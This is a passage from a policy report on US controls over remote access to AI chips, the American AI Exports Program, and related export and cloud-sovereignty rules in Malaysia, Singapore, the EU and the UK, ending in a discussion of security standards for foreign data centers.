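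Lawyers already expected more work of this kind when the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* advised companies to prepare to check customers more closely and keep records of individual transactions. The Institute for Security and Technology also expected the bill to require more know-your-customer checks.

Operators can usually comply with section 744.24 when customers are open about who they are, and suppliers can comply in part by making disclosure a condition of sale. The rule will probably stop companies such as Alibaba from openly renting thousands of chips without BIS's permission, but it is much less likely to stop a company that is willing to use front companies and keep each rental small.

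### The legal status of earlier rentals

BIS also made claims in the rule about data centers that had served Chinese companies before November, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. The dispute affects companies that have already finished their projects, because they could face penalties now if a rental in 2025 needed a license at the time. If the requirement began in November 2026, they need licenses only for future activity.

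The rule's wording gives the companies an argument that their service was legal before the rule. BIS wrote that it was "adding" an end-use control, and it gave existing providers 90 days to get a license if they wished to continue, which would be odd if the service had already been illegal. BIS also called the control "a logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing ones did not cover the service.

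Congress's behavior is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says that what many saw as a gap in BIS's authority helped persuade the House to pass the bill. Senators from both parties, including Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Ron Wyden, sponsored or cosponsored the Senate version.

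BIS has a better case against deployments that its May 2025 guidance on weapons and military intelligence already covered. It could also argue that a customer who paid for particular machines and kept them for years had in effect received them, so the headquarters test would apply. Those arguments depend on the facts of each contract, and they would not make ordinary commercial rentals illegal.

The bill would also make the rule easier to defend in court, because it would let BIS regulate remote access directly. At present, BIS has to describe a new rental as a change in the end use of hardware. A court might find that description strained when the chips had always been for rent and only the customer's nationality had changed.

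### Who wrote the rule

BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council, which coordinates security policy, had written the rule and directed the work on it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The claim is hard to reconcile with some of the other evidence. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published days before the release, cited two people familiar with the process and described Commerce as the department finishing the text. It added that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. The rule also lists two BIS officials as contacts for questions. The Treasury could still have had a large role, since officials from several departments often work on the same draft.

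The departments were already arguing in public. On November 13, Rupar (2026), a journalist, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the Treasury and three other departments or agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Three days later, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council for the new rule. BIS might have been acknowledging who drafted the rule, or it might have been assigning responsibility for a rule that will anger some chip buyers.

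Who wrote the rule could affect how it works in practice, though not who has to obey it. BIS will decide license applications and explain what "linked" and "commercial recommender system" mean. If other departments chose those words, BIS may need to consult them before answering, and operators have only until February to obtain licenses for existing services.

### Early reactions and the comment period

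On the day the rule was released, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, called it an important step in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) and said that China had been using such loopholes "for years". McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the rule closed the loophole that had let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely.

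The rule narrows Chinese companies' remote access to computing power. They can still rent smaller amounts without a license, use unlimited computing power for recommendations and, it seems, rent in the United States. They can also rent larger amounts abroad if BIS approves. How much the rule reduces their computing power depends mainly on how many licenses BIS grants, and the policy of case-by-case review does not indicate how many that will be. The Institute for Security and Technology had called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips, and the rule makes large, open rentals harder.

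Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises the industry, says that companies had generally expected some of the changes but not others, and that the unexpected ones will have major effects on many industries. It identifies the 12-million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main subjects for comments. Data center companies would benefit from a higher threshold, since three racks of current chips can exceed the current one. They could also ask BIS to measure each customer separately or to define a link more narrowly. Supporters of stricter controls could ask BIS to count a customer's rentals from all providers together, although no single provider could see that total.

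Commerce issued the rule without the usual comment period on a proposal. According to Johnson, it relied on the 2018 export control law to do this. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and can revise the rule afterward. Existing providers must have their licenses about four weeks after the comment period ends, so many will have to decide whether to keep their Chinese customers before they know if BIS will change the threshold.

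## The American AI Exports Program

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies selected for the American AI Exports Program, through which the government will help them sell American AI abroad. BIS, which controls much of the equipment the program promotes, released its remote access rule the same day. President Trump ordered the program in Executive Order 14320 of July 23, 2025, and gave Commerce 90 days to establish it, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

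The International Trade Administration (ITA), Commerce's export promotion agency, runs the program. The program's stated aims are to preserve American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Commerce announced it on October 21, 2025, the last day of the 90-day deadline, but did not invite proposals until April 1, 2026. Commerce has since renamed the program American SI Exports. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

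### The five layers of a package

Companies apply as consortia. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers a complete package to any suitable buyer, while an on-demand consortium forms for one deal and supplies only what that deal needs. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce said in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that its spring call would include both kinds. But the call, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), was open only to pre-set consortia. It ran until June 30.

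A "full-stack" package has five layers:

1. hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, data center storage, networking and cloud services
2. data pipelines and labeling systems, which prepare data for use in AI models
3. AI models and systems
4. security measures for those models and systems
5. applications for a particular job or field, such as health care, farming or defense

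For example, a consortium might offer Brazilian hospitals a system for reading X-rays. One member could sell them the servers or rent them computing power from an American company's data center in São Paulo. Other members would label the scans, supply the model, secure the system and write the program that doctors use.

An "anchor member" leads the consortium and must be an American company without a foreign parent. The company that provides the most value in each layer must be a member. The ITA set no minimum number of members, and one member can cover several layers, so a company with a business as broad as Microsoft's could apparently apply alone.

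### American content and Chinese companies

The ITA presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting parts, assembly and related services. Suppose the Brazilian package includes $70 million of servers and $30 million of American-made cooling and power equipment. If American parts and assembly account for $14 million of the servers' value, the American share is:

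(30 + 14) ÷ 100 = 44 percent

The consortium would be $7 million short. Many applicants could have this problem, because the chips are usually the most expensive part of an AI server and Nvidia has most of them made in Taiwan. BIS claims jurisdiction over those chips because American tools helped make them, but the ITA goes by where they were manufactured, so a chip can be subject to US export controls and still add little to the American content a package needs for promotion.

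The ITA can ask a consortium that falls short of 51 percent to adjust its package, and it can still accept the package if the Commerce Secretary decides that doing so is in the national interest. Reaching 51 percent does not guarantee acceptance.

The rules on Chinese companies are firmer. A consortium cannot have members, subcontractors or local partners that are based in a "country of concern" or majority-owned by investors there. The term comes from the 2026 defense authorization act, and Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* explains that it currently means China, including Hong Kong and Macau. A data-labeling firm with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder could still join if that shareholder did not control it.

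A package also cannot include models from Chinese developers, such as Alibaba's Qwen, even if anyone can download them. The ITA did not address American models built by training Qwen further. An open model from a French developer would be acceptable if a majority American-owned company deployed and supported it.

The program is less strict about hardware. Applicants must disclose any hardware in the package from Chinese companies, which implies that some is allowed. A Chinese cable maker could presumably be an ordinary vendor but not a subcontractor, though the ITA did not explain how to distinguish the two roles. BIS was much stricter in its 2024 program for foreign data centers, which asked for a supply chain with no Chinese vendors.

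### What a designated consortium receives

Commerce calls an accepted consortium "designated" and adds its package to a menu that American officials show to foreign buyers. The consortium may also get introductions to foreign governments, priority in export license reviews, and referrals to federal lenders. Under the call, officials must provide at least one of these benefits, but only when they think it serves American interests.

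A designated consortium still needs every license that the EAR require. BIS can review its applications sooner, but the program doesn't change the standard for approval. A faster review makes no difference for ordinary buyers in Poland, who need no license for AI chips, but it could help a good deal in Brazil, where since November 2026 suppliers have needed a license to sell advanced chips even to a hospital.

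Export enforcement can also keep a company out of the program. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs*, the department can reject a proposal if someone associated with a member is under criminal investigation over export controls.

The program's call for proposals promised accepted companies only referrals to lenders, each of which still applies its own standards. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (October 2025) had reported that these companies would get federal loans and government investment. The Institute for Progress estimates that the two most likely lenders have about $305 billion between them for the next six years. They are the International Development Finance Corporation, which backs private projects in developing countries, and the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports.

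IFP points out that $305 billion is less than half of the $650 billion it expects the largest American cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026 alone. Spread over six years, the $305 billion comes to about $51 billion a year, or 8 percent of the companies' expected 2026 investment. The two lenders also finance mines, power plants and roads, and the Export-Import Bank's leaders have signaled that energy and minerals could take up all of its remaining $100 billion.

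### Security by contract

The requirements for the fourth layer of a package are much less demanding than the security list BIS wrote for data centers in January 2025. The anchor member has to describe the package's privacy and security measures and identify the standards they meet. The International Trade Administration (ITA) suggests NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing risk, and NIST's 800-53B, which sorts security controls into low, moderate and high baselines. The ITA did not choose a baseline, and applicants can instead propose "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets."

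These requirements apply to the consortium. A foreign buyer does not have to screen its staff, report its customers, admit inspectors or hire an outside assessor unless an export license or its own contract requires it.

The consortium could in principle use a contract to set some of the kinds of conditions a regulator might set. It could require the Brazilian hospitals to follow particular NIST controls, and withdraw its support if they did not. Contracts like this would extend American standards to countries such as Poland, where BIS generally has no license to attach conditions to. Microsoft's private agreement with G42 works roughly this way.

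But the program does not make consortia do this. They must offer all five layers, but the ITA accepts that a sale may use only some of them, so a buyer could apparently take the chips without the security measures. The call also contains no procedure for checking a package after the sale. Enforcement would be up to the seller, which may be reluctant to punish a customer it wants to sell to again. Where BIS requires a license, the license conditions are likely to matter more than anything in the fourth layer.

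### Applications and designations

The International Trade Administration (ITA) received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials were concerned that the Commerce and State Departments had too few people for the work.

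The ITA had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide on it within another 60 days. On that schedule, a complete application that arrived on the last day would have received a decision by about September 19. Commerce named the first 33 consortia eight weeks after that. It may have refused some of the other 45 applications and still be reviewing the rest. There is no cap on designations, and rejected applicants can revise their proposals and reapply.

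Salesforce, an American maker of business software, leads one of the 33 consortia. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that its package runs on the company's cloud system, with infrastructure in the United States. The package offers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, based on models from Salesforce and other companies. A foreign ministry that bought it might not receive any chips.

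A standing team could apply without naming a customer, so the designations do not measure foreign demand. The on-demand phase, which Commerce planned to open on November 30, 2026, should provide better evidence because each application starts from a particular deal.

Meanwhile, the government has continued to arrange very large chip exports country by country. On November 23, a week after the designations, Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. According to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centers in Qatar. The deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. Commerce compared the deal to earlier ones in the Gulf and did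 not present it as a sale under the exports program.

If the biggest buyers can negotiate directly with Washington, the program has to be useful in other ways. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use it as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Their concern is justified. By IFP's count, American companies already accounted for more than half of the money invested in AI data centers outside the United States in 2025. Salesforce says its technology supported government work in more than 30 countries before Commerce designated its package.

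The ITA said that a proposal would generally have a stronger case if American help could sway a buyer who was also considering Chinese technology. But it allowed designations for any market, and it intended to designate every proposal it found to be in the national interest. With 33 packages to promote and too few staff, officials may spend much of their time on sales that would have happened without their help.

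IFP suggests measuring results by how soon data centers start operating, how fully customers use them and whether those customers renew their cloud contracts. These measures would be more informative than announced investments. IFP cites as a warning a 1-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. However, even high usage wouldn't show whether the owner would have built the data center without help.

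### Exporting cloud services instead of chips

In its response to Commerce's request for advice in December 2025, IFP proposed that the program favor cloud services run by American companies over sales of chips, at least in countries that are not close allies. The service could run from a data center in the customer's country or abroad.

IFP's first two reasons are commercial. A new data center can take years to build, but a cloud company can often serve a customer from an existing one. The company can also start small and add capacity as demand grows, which suits governments that don't yet know what they want from AI.

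IFP also expects cloud customers to stay longer than customers who own their servers. Cloud customers pay every month for computing, software and support, so a Chinese competitor would have to replace all three to win them over. But a customer that owns Nvidia servers can run Chinese software on them.

IFP's security argument resembles the case for American operators in the Gulf, who can screen their customers and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. IFP claims that a direct sale gives up visibility and control once the chips cross the border. This is overstated where a license requires reports and inspections, but nearly true where no license is needed.

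Commerce adopted part of the proposal by listing cloud services in the first layer, which made them eligible, but it gave them no preference over chip sales. BIS's November rule does more to favor them, because it exempts American companies from the new license requirement in Brazil and Indonesia, which IFP had named as priorities for the program. In the Brazilian example, the consortium can now avoid the license by keeping the servers in an American company's data center and renting them to the hospitals.

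### Buyers who want ownership or several suppliers

IFP acknowledges that what it calls "stickiness" is a drawback for many buyers, writing that most countries want American technology "but not American dependency". It expects countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria to hedge between the United States and China, and warns that they may see an offer of long-term partnership as coercion.

An operator's power to cut off customers has the same problem. If the United States sanctioned the owner of the Brazilian hospitals, an American cloud company would have to stop serving them. If the hospitals had their own servers, they could keep reading X-rays, though they might lose repairs and updates. Gulf buyers with enough money and influence have insisted on owning at least some of their chips, as QAI's share of the Qatar deal shows.

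IFP proposes to address these concerns with data centers inside the customer's country and with confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it. A local data center helps a government enforce its own privacy laws, and confidential computing can keep the American operator from reading patients' records. But neither prevents the operator from ending the service. Confidential computing also weakens IFP's security argument somewhat, because an operator that cannot see a customer's data has a harder time telling what the customer is doing. The operator can still see who is paying and how much computing power they use.

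IFP also suggests giving buyers tools to test American models themselves and compare them with rival models. This would help a government that doubts an American company's claims about its product, but it would not make the government less dependent on that company after it signed the contract.

In exceptional cases, Commerce can let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country. A French developer could supply the model for a package sold in France but would not qualify as a National Champion Enterprise in a package for Morocco.

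Buyers can also divide their orders. Chinese companies cannot be part of a consortium, but the ITA did not require customers to stop buying from them. A government could run its hospitals on an American package and its tax office on Huawei equipment, unless an export license or a separate agreement prevented it. That would reduce its dependence on either supplier, although it would have to pay for two systems and train people to run both.

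## Rules in Malaysia, Singapore, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Countries that host, buy or re-export American AI chips have their own export laws, which mostly cover goods and data leaving their territory. Malaysia, Singapore, the EU and the UK do not require a license just because a foreign company rents processors in a local data center. American law has covered large rentals to Chinese companies since November 2026, so a local operator can now need permission from the US government even when local law does not require a license.

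### Malaysia's permit for chips leaving the country

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for American high-performance AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025), companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before handling such a shipment.

The chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic items, so the ministry used a "catch-all" power in section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, that section lets the ministry regulate unlisted goods if someone knows or reasonably believes that they may be used for weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) also describes the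 directive's purpose as restricting chips that may be used in activities related to such weapons.

This legal basis looks narrower than the announcement, which covered all exports. If a data center in Johor sells 500 used H100s to a bank in Bangkok, the announcement implies that it needs a permit. But the seller could argue that section 12 doesn't apply, because nobody suspects the bank of building weapons. A cautious seller would notify the ministry anyway. The ministry said in 2025 that it was considering adding the chips to the strategic items list, which would remove the doubt, but there seems to be no record of it having done so.

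The phrase "US origin" is also awkward, because most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. The ministry presumably meant to include them, since the permit requirement would otherwise exclude nearly every chip that matters.

The permit does not cover chips entering Malaysia, chips transferred within the country or computing power rented to foreigners. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with training data on hard drives would not have needed a permit, because the servers they used stayed in the country.

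### Enforcement without a list of buyers

Malaysia's deputy trade minister told parliament on November 19, 2026, that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Twelve days later, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Malaysia lacked proper records of who had bought the chips. He asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

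The permit creates a record when an honest company declares an outgoing shipment, but a smuggler will label the servers as something else. To notice that 200 servers are missing, an inspector has to know that 1,000 arrived and where they were supposed to go. Nvidia and the server makers hold much of that information. BIS will collect more of it now that sellers need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia. But license records are normally confidential, so Commerce would have to agree to share them.

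There seems to be no public record of a prosecution under the 2025 directive. That could mean few chips have left illegally, or that the authorities have not been able to find them. Johari's request makes the second explanation more plausible.

### Malaysia's response to the November rule

Johari said on November 18 that data center operators should comply with the American rule. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Most of those data centers are of little use for AI without American chips.

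He also asked the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and the rule's treatment of services that data centers provide to third parties. The government planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the details (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026)). Waiting for that notice is risky for an operator with large Chinese customers, because its 90 days to obtain a license began when the rule took effect.

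Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described the American demands differently on December 1, when he told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies be exported only to the United States, but would reject similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had put this position to President Trump in Manila.

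According to law firms and news reports, the November rule contains no such condition. It restricts the chips used in Malaysian data centers, while Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysian factories. He may have been referring to separate trade negotiations, since he mentioned "existing agreements". His refusal does not directly conflict with the rule, which leaves Chinese companies free to build chip factories in Malaysia. He did not say whether Malaysia would help enforce limits on what those companies can rent.

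### Singapore's fraud cases

Although Singapore does not enforce American export controls, its fraud cases are the region's most serious known prosecutions over AI servers.

The largest case concerns three companies in the Aperia group. Prosecutors say three of the group's officers told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Each officer faces eight fraud charges, each carrying up to 20 years in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). One of them, Alan Wei, is also accused of putting about S$38 million in criminal proceeds toward a S$55 million house, which the police have barred from sale. The Edge Singapore reported that Wei pleaded not guilty and that his lawyer called the charges "misconceived".

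The servers went on to Malaysia and may contain Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Prosecutors have to prove that the buyers knowingly gave the suppliers a false answer, but not where the servers ended up or that anyone broke American law. This makes the law useful for protecting American controls, because BIS relies on sellers asking who will use the chips.

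Fraud law does not restrict a sale if the buyer tells the truth. In a separate case, Li Ming allegedly told Supermicro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold its servers and lease them to other companies. The police say this was false. If it had been true, and the company had named a developer in Beijing as its main customer, there would have been no fraud, and Supermicro would have had to decide whether American law allowed the sale.

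Singapore customs officers joined the police in investigating Megaspeed and other companies. The Ministry of Home Affairs says no foreign government had asked for the investigation. Singapore has its own Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which covers items that groups of countries have agreed to control, so the country's refusal to enforce foreign rules applies to unilateral ones such as BIS's chip controls.

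Border checks in Singapore can reach only a small part of the trade. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, according to 2025 figures, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the vast majority never cross Singapore's borders, because buyers record the sale there and have the hardware delivered elsewhere. Singapore can still prosecute someone for a false statement made there, even when the servers go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia and its customs officers never see them.

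### Singapore's response and its new data center law

On November 17, Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use their chips. Officials from the two countries met the same day and agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). The offer gives BIS some of what it wants without committing Singapore to punish rentals that are legal there.

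American officials welcomed it. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's undersecretary for economic affairs, said on December 1 that the United States wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", two weeks after BIS had named the country a diversion risk. He said officials need to know who can use a chip remotely as well as where it is installed (Garekar, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, 2026). No such standard exists yet, and the short-term effect on supply is unclear. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said in late November that Singapore had not confirmed whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers there.

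Singapore did pass a general law on data centers before the American rule appeared. Under the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which parliament approved on October 7, 2026, two groups need a license covering security and resilience:

- data centers that serve outside customers and have at least 10 megawatts of computing equipment
- cloud providers that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore

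License holders must manage physical and digital security risks, prepare for disasters and report serious incidents. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers are large enough to be covered and that the regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10 percent of its turnover in Singapore. The government is still writing the detailed requirements.

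The law is meant to keep banks, shops and public services running. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, cites as an example a 2023 cooling failure that disrupted 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals. It mentions no duty to find out who owns a foreign customer or what the customer is training.

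BIS's limit for Chinese customers is equivalent to 95 servers with eight H100s each. Each server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so together they need roughly 1 megawatt. Singapore requires the security license only once a data center has ten times as much equipment, or about 7,800 H100s. A small operator could therefore need an American license for its Chinese tenant but no Singaporean security license.

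The bill includes one mechanism that could serve American aims. Singapore rations new data center capacity because land and power are scarce, and the government can turn the promises a company makes to win capacity into license conditions. The ministry mentions "strategic, economic, and green energy commitments". The government could perhaps add a commitment to identify the owners of large customers, and Singapore would then be enforcing its own license rather than an American rule.

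### AI chips on the European and British lists

The EU's dual-use rules are in Regulation 2021/821. Its Annex I lists the goods, software and technology that need a license to leave the EU, and national authorities issue the licenses. Most listed items can move freely between member states, so a German company can send servers to Poland without a license.

Annex I has long covered powerful computers, but it measures them by their speed with 64-bit numbers, which matter for weather forecasting and nuclear simulation. AI developers mostly use 16-bit or shorter numbers, and Nvidia has sacrificed 64-bit speed in its newest AI chips. A GB300 would therefore score far below an H100 on the older European test, even though its TPP is nearly four times as high.

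The European Commission updated the list in September 2025, and the changes took effect that November. The additions included quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and "advanced computing integrated circuits". The Commission's example of these circuits was programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after buying them. An exporter has to compare each processor with the technical limits in the European entry, because classification under the American entry 3A090 has no force in EU law.

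The UK has kept its own export control list since leaving the EU, although EU rules still apply to exports from Northern Ireland. In April 2024 it added national controls on quantum computers and some semiconductor technology, such as chips designed to work at extremely low temperatures. These controls were not aimed at the processors in ordinary AI data centers.

Both systems can also require a license for an unlisted item because of its intended use, such as in weapons of mass destruction. Since 2022 the UK has been able to do this for military uses in China. A British company selling AI servers to a Chinese military institute could therefore need a license even if the servers are not on the list, while a sale to a Chinese supermarket would need one only if they are.

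### When using a cloud service counts as an export

Under the EU regulation, sending listed software or technology abroad electronically is an export. So is "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to someone outside the EU. If a company in Munich puts a controlled turbine design in an online folder that a colleague in Dubai can open, the company has exported the design, even if the colleague never opens it.

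Rules on storing controlled technology in the cloud differ by country. German guidance has treated uploading it to a server outside the EU as an export, even when only people in Germany will read it. Under British guidance, whether an upload is an export depends on where the sender and intended recipient are, not where the server is, provided the company uses safeguards such as end-to-end encryption. Uploading the same file to a server in Virginia can therefore require a license in Germany but not in Britain. American rules are closer to the British approach and generally exempt files encrypted from end to end, unless the owner deliberately stores them in a D:5 country or Russia.

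Whether a provider exports software by running it on a server may depend on whether the customer can download it. If the customer can download a controlled program, the provider has made it available. If the customer can only send in data and receive an answer, it never gets the program, and BIS concluded in 2014 that this was not an export. The European wording leaves more room to treat this as an export, because a provider arguably makes software available to anyone who can use it.

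Renting a bare processor raises less doubt. If a developer in Shanghai rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt to train a shopping assistant with its own code and data, the chips stay in Germany and the operator sends no software or technology abroad. The developer downloads the finished model, but the EU list does not cover ordinary model weights, and EU law treats whoever decides on the transmission, here the developer, as the exporter. The operator therefore needs no German license, and it would need no British license if the chips were in Manchester.

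The operator would need an American license, because 1,000 H100s are above BIS's threshold for Chinese customers. The main differences look like this:

| Law | Shipping the H100s from the data center to Shanghai | Renting 1,000 of them to the Shanghai developer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | License needed, with a presumption of denial | License needed, reviewed case by case |
| Malaysia | Permit needed, on the ministry's reading | No permit |
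| Singapore | Depends on its own control list; lying to the supplier is a crime | No export license |
| EU and UK | Depends on the control list and the intended use | No export license for ordinary commercial use |

The answer could change if the developer were working on weapons. The EU regulation also controls "technical assistance", including technical services related to listed items, when the provider knows or has been told that the items may be used for certain military or weapons purposes. A regulator might argue that renting out a listed supercomputer for missile design counts as technical assistance. Even then, the control would depend on what the customer was doing, whereas BIS's test depends mainly on where the customer is headquartered.

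### European sovereignty requirements for cloud providers

Europeans apply ownership tests to the companies that sell cloud services rather than the customers who rent them. Their main worry is American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid order, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had not happened.

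France has gone furthest. Its cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services under a standard called SecNumCloud, which French government bodies are supposed to use for particularly sensitive data. Since 2022, the standard has required providers to have their headquarters in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU can own at most 24 percent of a provider, and all such shareholders together can own at most 39 percent.

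Some drafts of the EU-wide cloud certification scheme, known as EUCS, included similar conditions. They would have reserved the scheme's highest level for providers that were free from foreign control and stored their data in the EU. The 2024 draft dropped those conditions after several member states objected. Governments still had not agreed on the scheme when the Commission proposed revising the underlying law in January 2026.

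In October 2025 the Commission published a framework for scoring cloud providers on sovereignty, including their exposure to foreign law and dependence on foreign suppliers, and applied it to one of its own tenders, worth up to €180 million. It has also promised a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly so that the most critical public services run on secure cloud capacity based in the EU.

These rules exclude American ownership more than American technology. S3NS, which the French defense group Thales controls, offers Google's cloud software and received SecNumCloud certification in December 2025. Google can earn money from the service but cannot control the company that runs it.

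### Whether the American objection works both ways

The Office of the US Trade Representative has listed both SecNumCloud and the EUCS drafts in its annual reports on foreign trade barriers. It objects that ownership limits exclude American providers no matter how well they protect data. For example, a provider could encrypt a ministry's files and let the ministry keep the keys, but still fail to qualify because of its shareholders.

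A careful Japanese operator in Johor could make the same complaint about the exemption for American companies in BIS's November rule. Both rules are also based on which country's courts can compel a company to cooperate. American courts can compel Microsoft, so BIS trusts it more and French officials trust it less.

Both governments also use market access to change who controls a company. Google had to let a French company run its service to qualify for France's most sensitive contracts. G42 has until April 2027 to become a "U.S. company" or apply to keep its license-free access to chips. If the American objection is that governments should judge providers by their conduct rather than their nationality, it also applies to the United States.

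The two sets of rules differ more in their reach. France decides who may store its own government's data, and an American provider that loses that business can still serve French companies. BIS, by contrast, regulates what a Malaysian company sells to a Chinese one in Malaysia. American officials can answer that nobody has to buy American chips and that buyers accept the conditions when they do. That is a good answer for chips sold after November 2026, but not for chips bought earlier, when no such conditions existed.

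The United States has a better argument about public contracts. It and the EU have joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, in which members promise to let each other's companies compete for many public contracts. BIS's chip rules break no similar promise to Malaysia, which has not joined. But the agreement has an exception for essential security interests, and the United States is in a weak position to argue for a narrow reading of that exception, because its own chip controls depend on a broad view of national security.

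## Whether required standards make foreign data centers more secure

When a foreign data center receives controlled chips, American officials worry that someone may ship the chips to China, or that customers who could not lawfully buy them may rent them instead. They also worry that a thief may copy the weights of a model stored there, and that the host country's government may seize the site or spy on it.

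The security list that BIS published in January 2025 is the most detailed the United States has written for such sites, although BIS never enforced it. Its main measures match up with the four dangers like this:

| Danger | Main measures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leave the building | Custody records, tamper detection, regular inventories | Buyers who never install the chips |
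| Forbidden customers rent them | Checks on users, usage logs | Front companies |
| Thieves copy model weights | FedRAMP High controls, staff screening, isolated storage, limits on outgoing data | The most capable foreign intelligence agencies |
| The host government seizes or spies on the site | Procedures against seizure, staff screening | Soldiers, court orders and pressure on local staff |

### Where an operator's precautions stop

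Custody records and inventories make it hard for a working data center to lose a thousand servers unnoticed, but they do little to stop a buyer that never meant to run a data center. In March 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, a senior executive of the American supplier took part, and stronger physical security at a foreign data center would not have stopped him.

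Locks and guards also do not stop a customer with a valid account, and a company that rents through several front companies can pass an operator's ownership checks.

Standards for operators can limit the damage a host government could do, but they can't remove the danger, because operators have to obey local courts and police. If an operator encrypts the model weights and keeps the keys in another country, soldiers who seize the data center get the chips but not the models, provided that someone cuts off the keys in time. Spying is harder to limit, since a government can order a local employee to copy data and forbid the employee to tell the operator.

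A host government could seize a data center full of exported AI chips. The United States has to manage this risk through its choice of host countries, its agreements with their governments and its control over replacement chips. There seems to be no public case of such a seizure, so estimates of the risk depend on judgments about each country.

### A breach at a certified cloud service

Most of the 2025 list was about protecting data and model weights, and its central requirement was FedRAMP High. A breach at Microsoft helps show what such certification achieves, because an official panel investigated the breach and published its findings.

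In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organizations that used Microsoft's Exchange Online. Federal agencies used the service under a FedRAMP authorization, though not necessarily at the High level. One victim was Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department later included FedRAMP High in its rules for foreign data centers.

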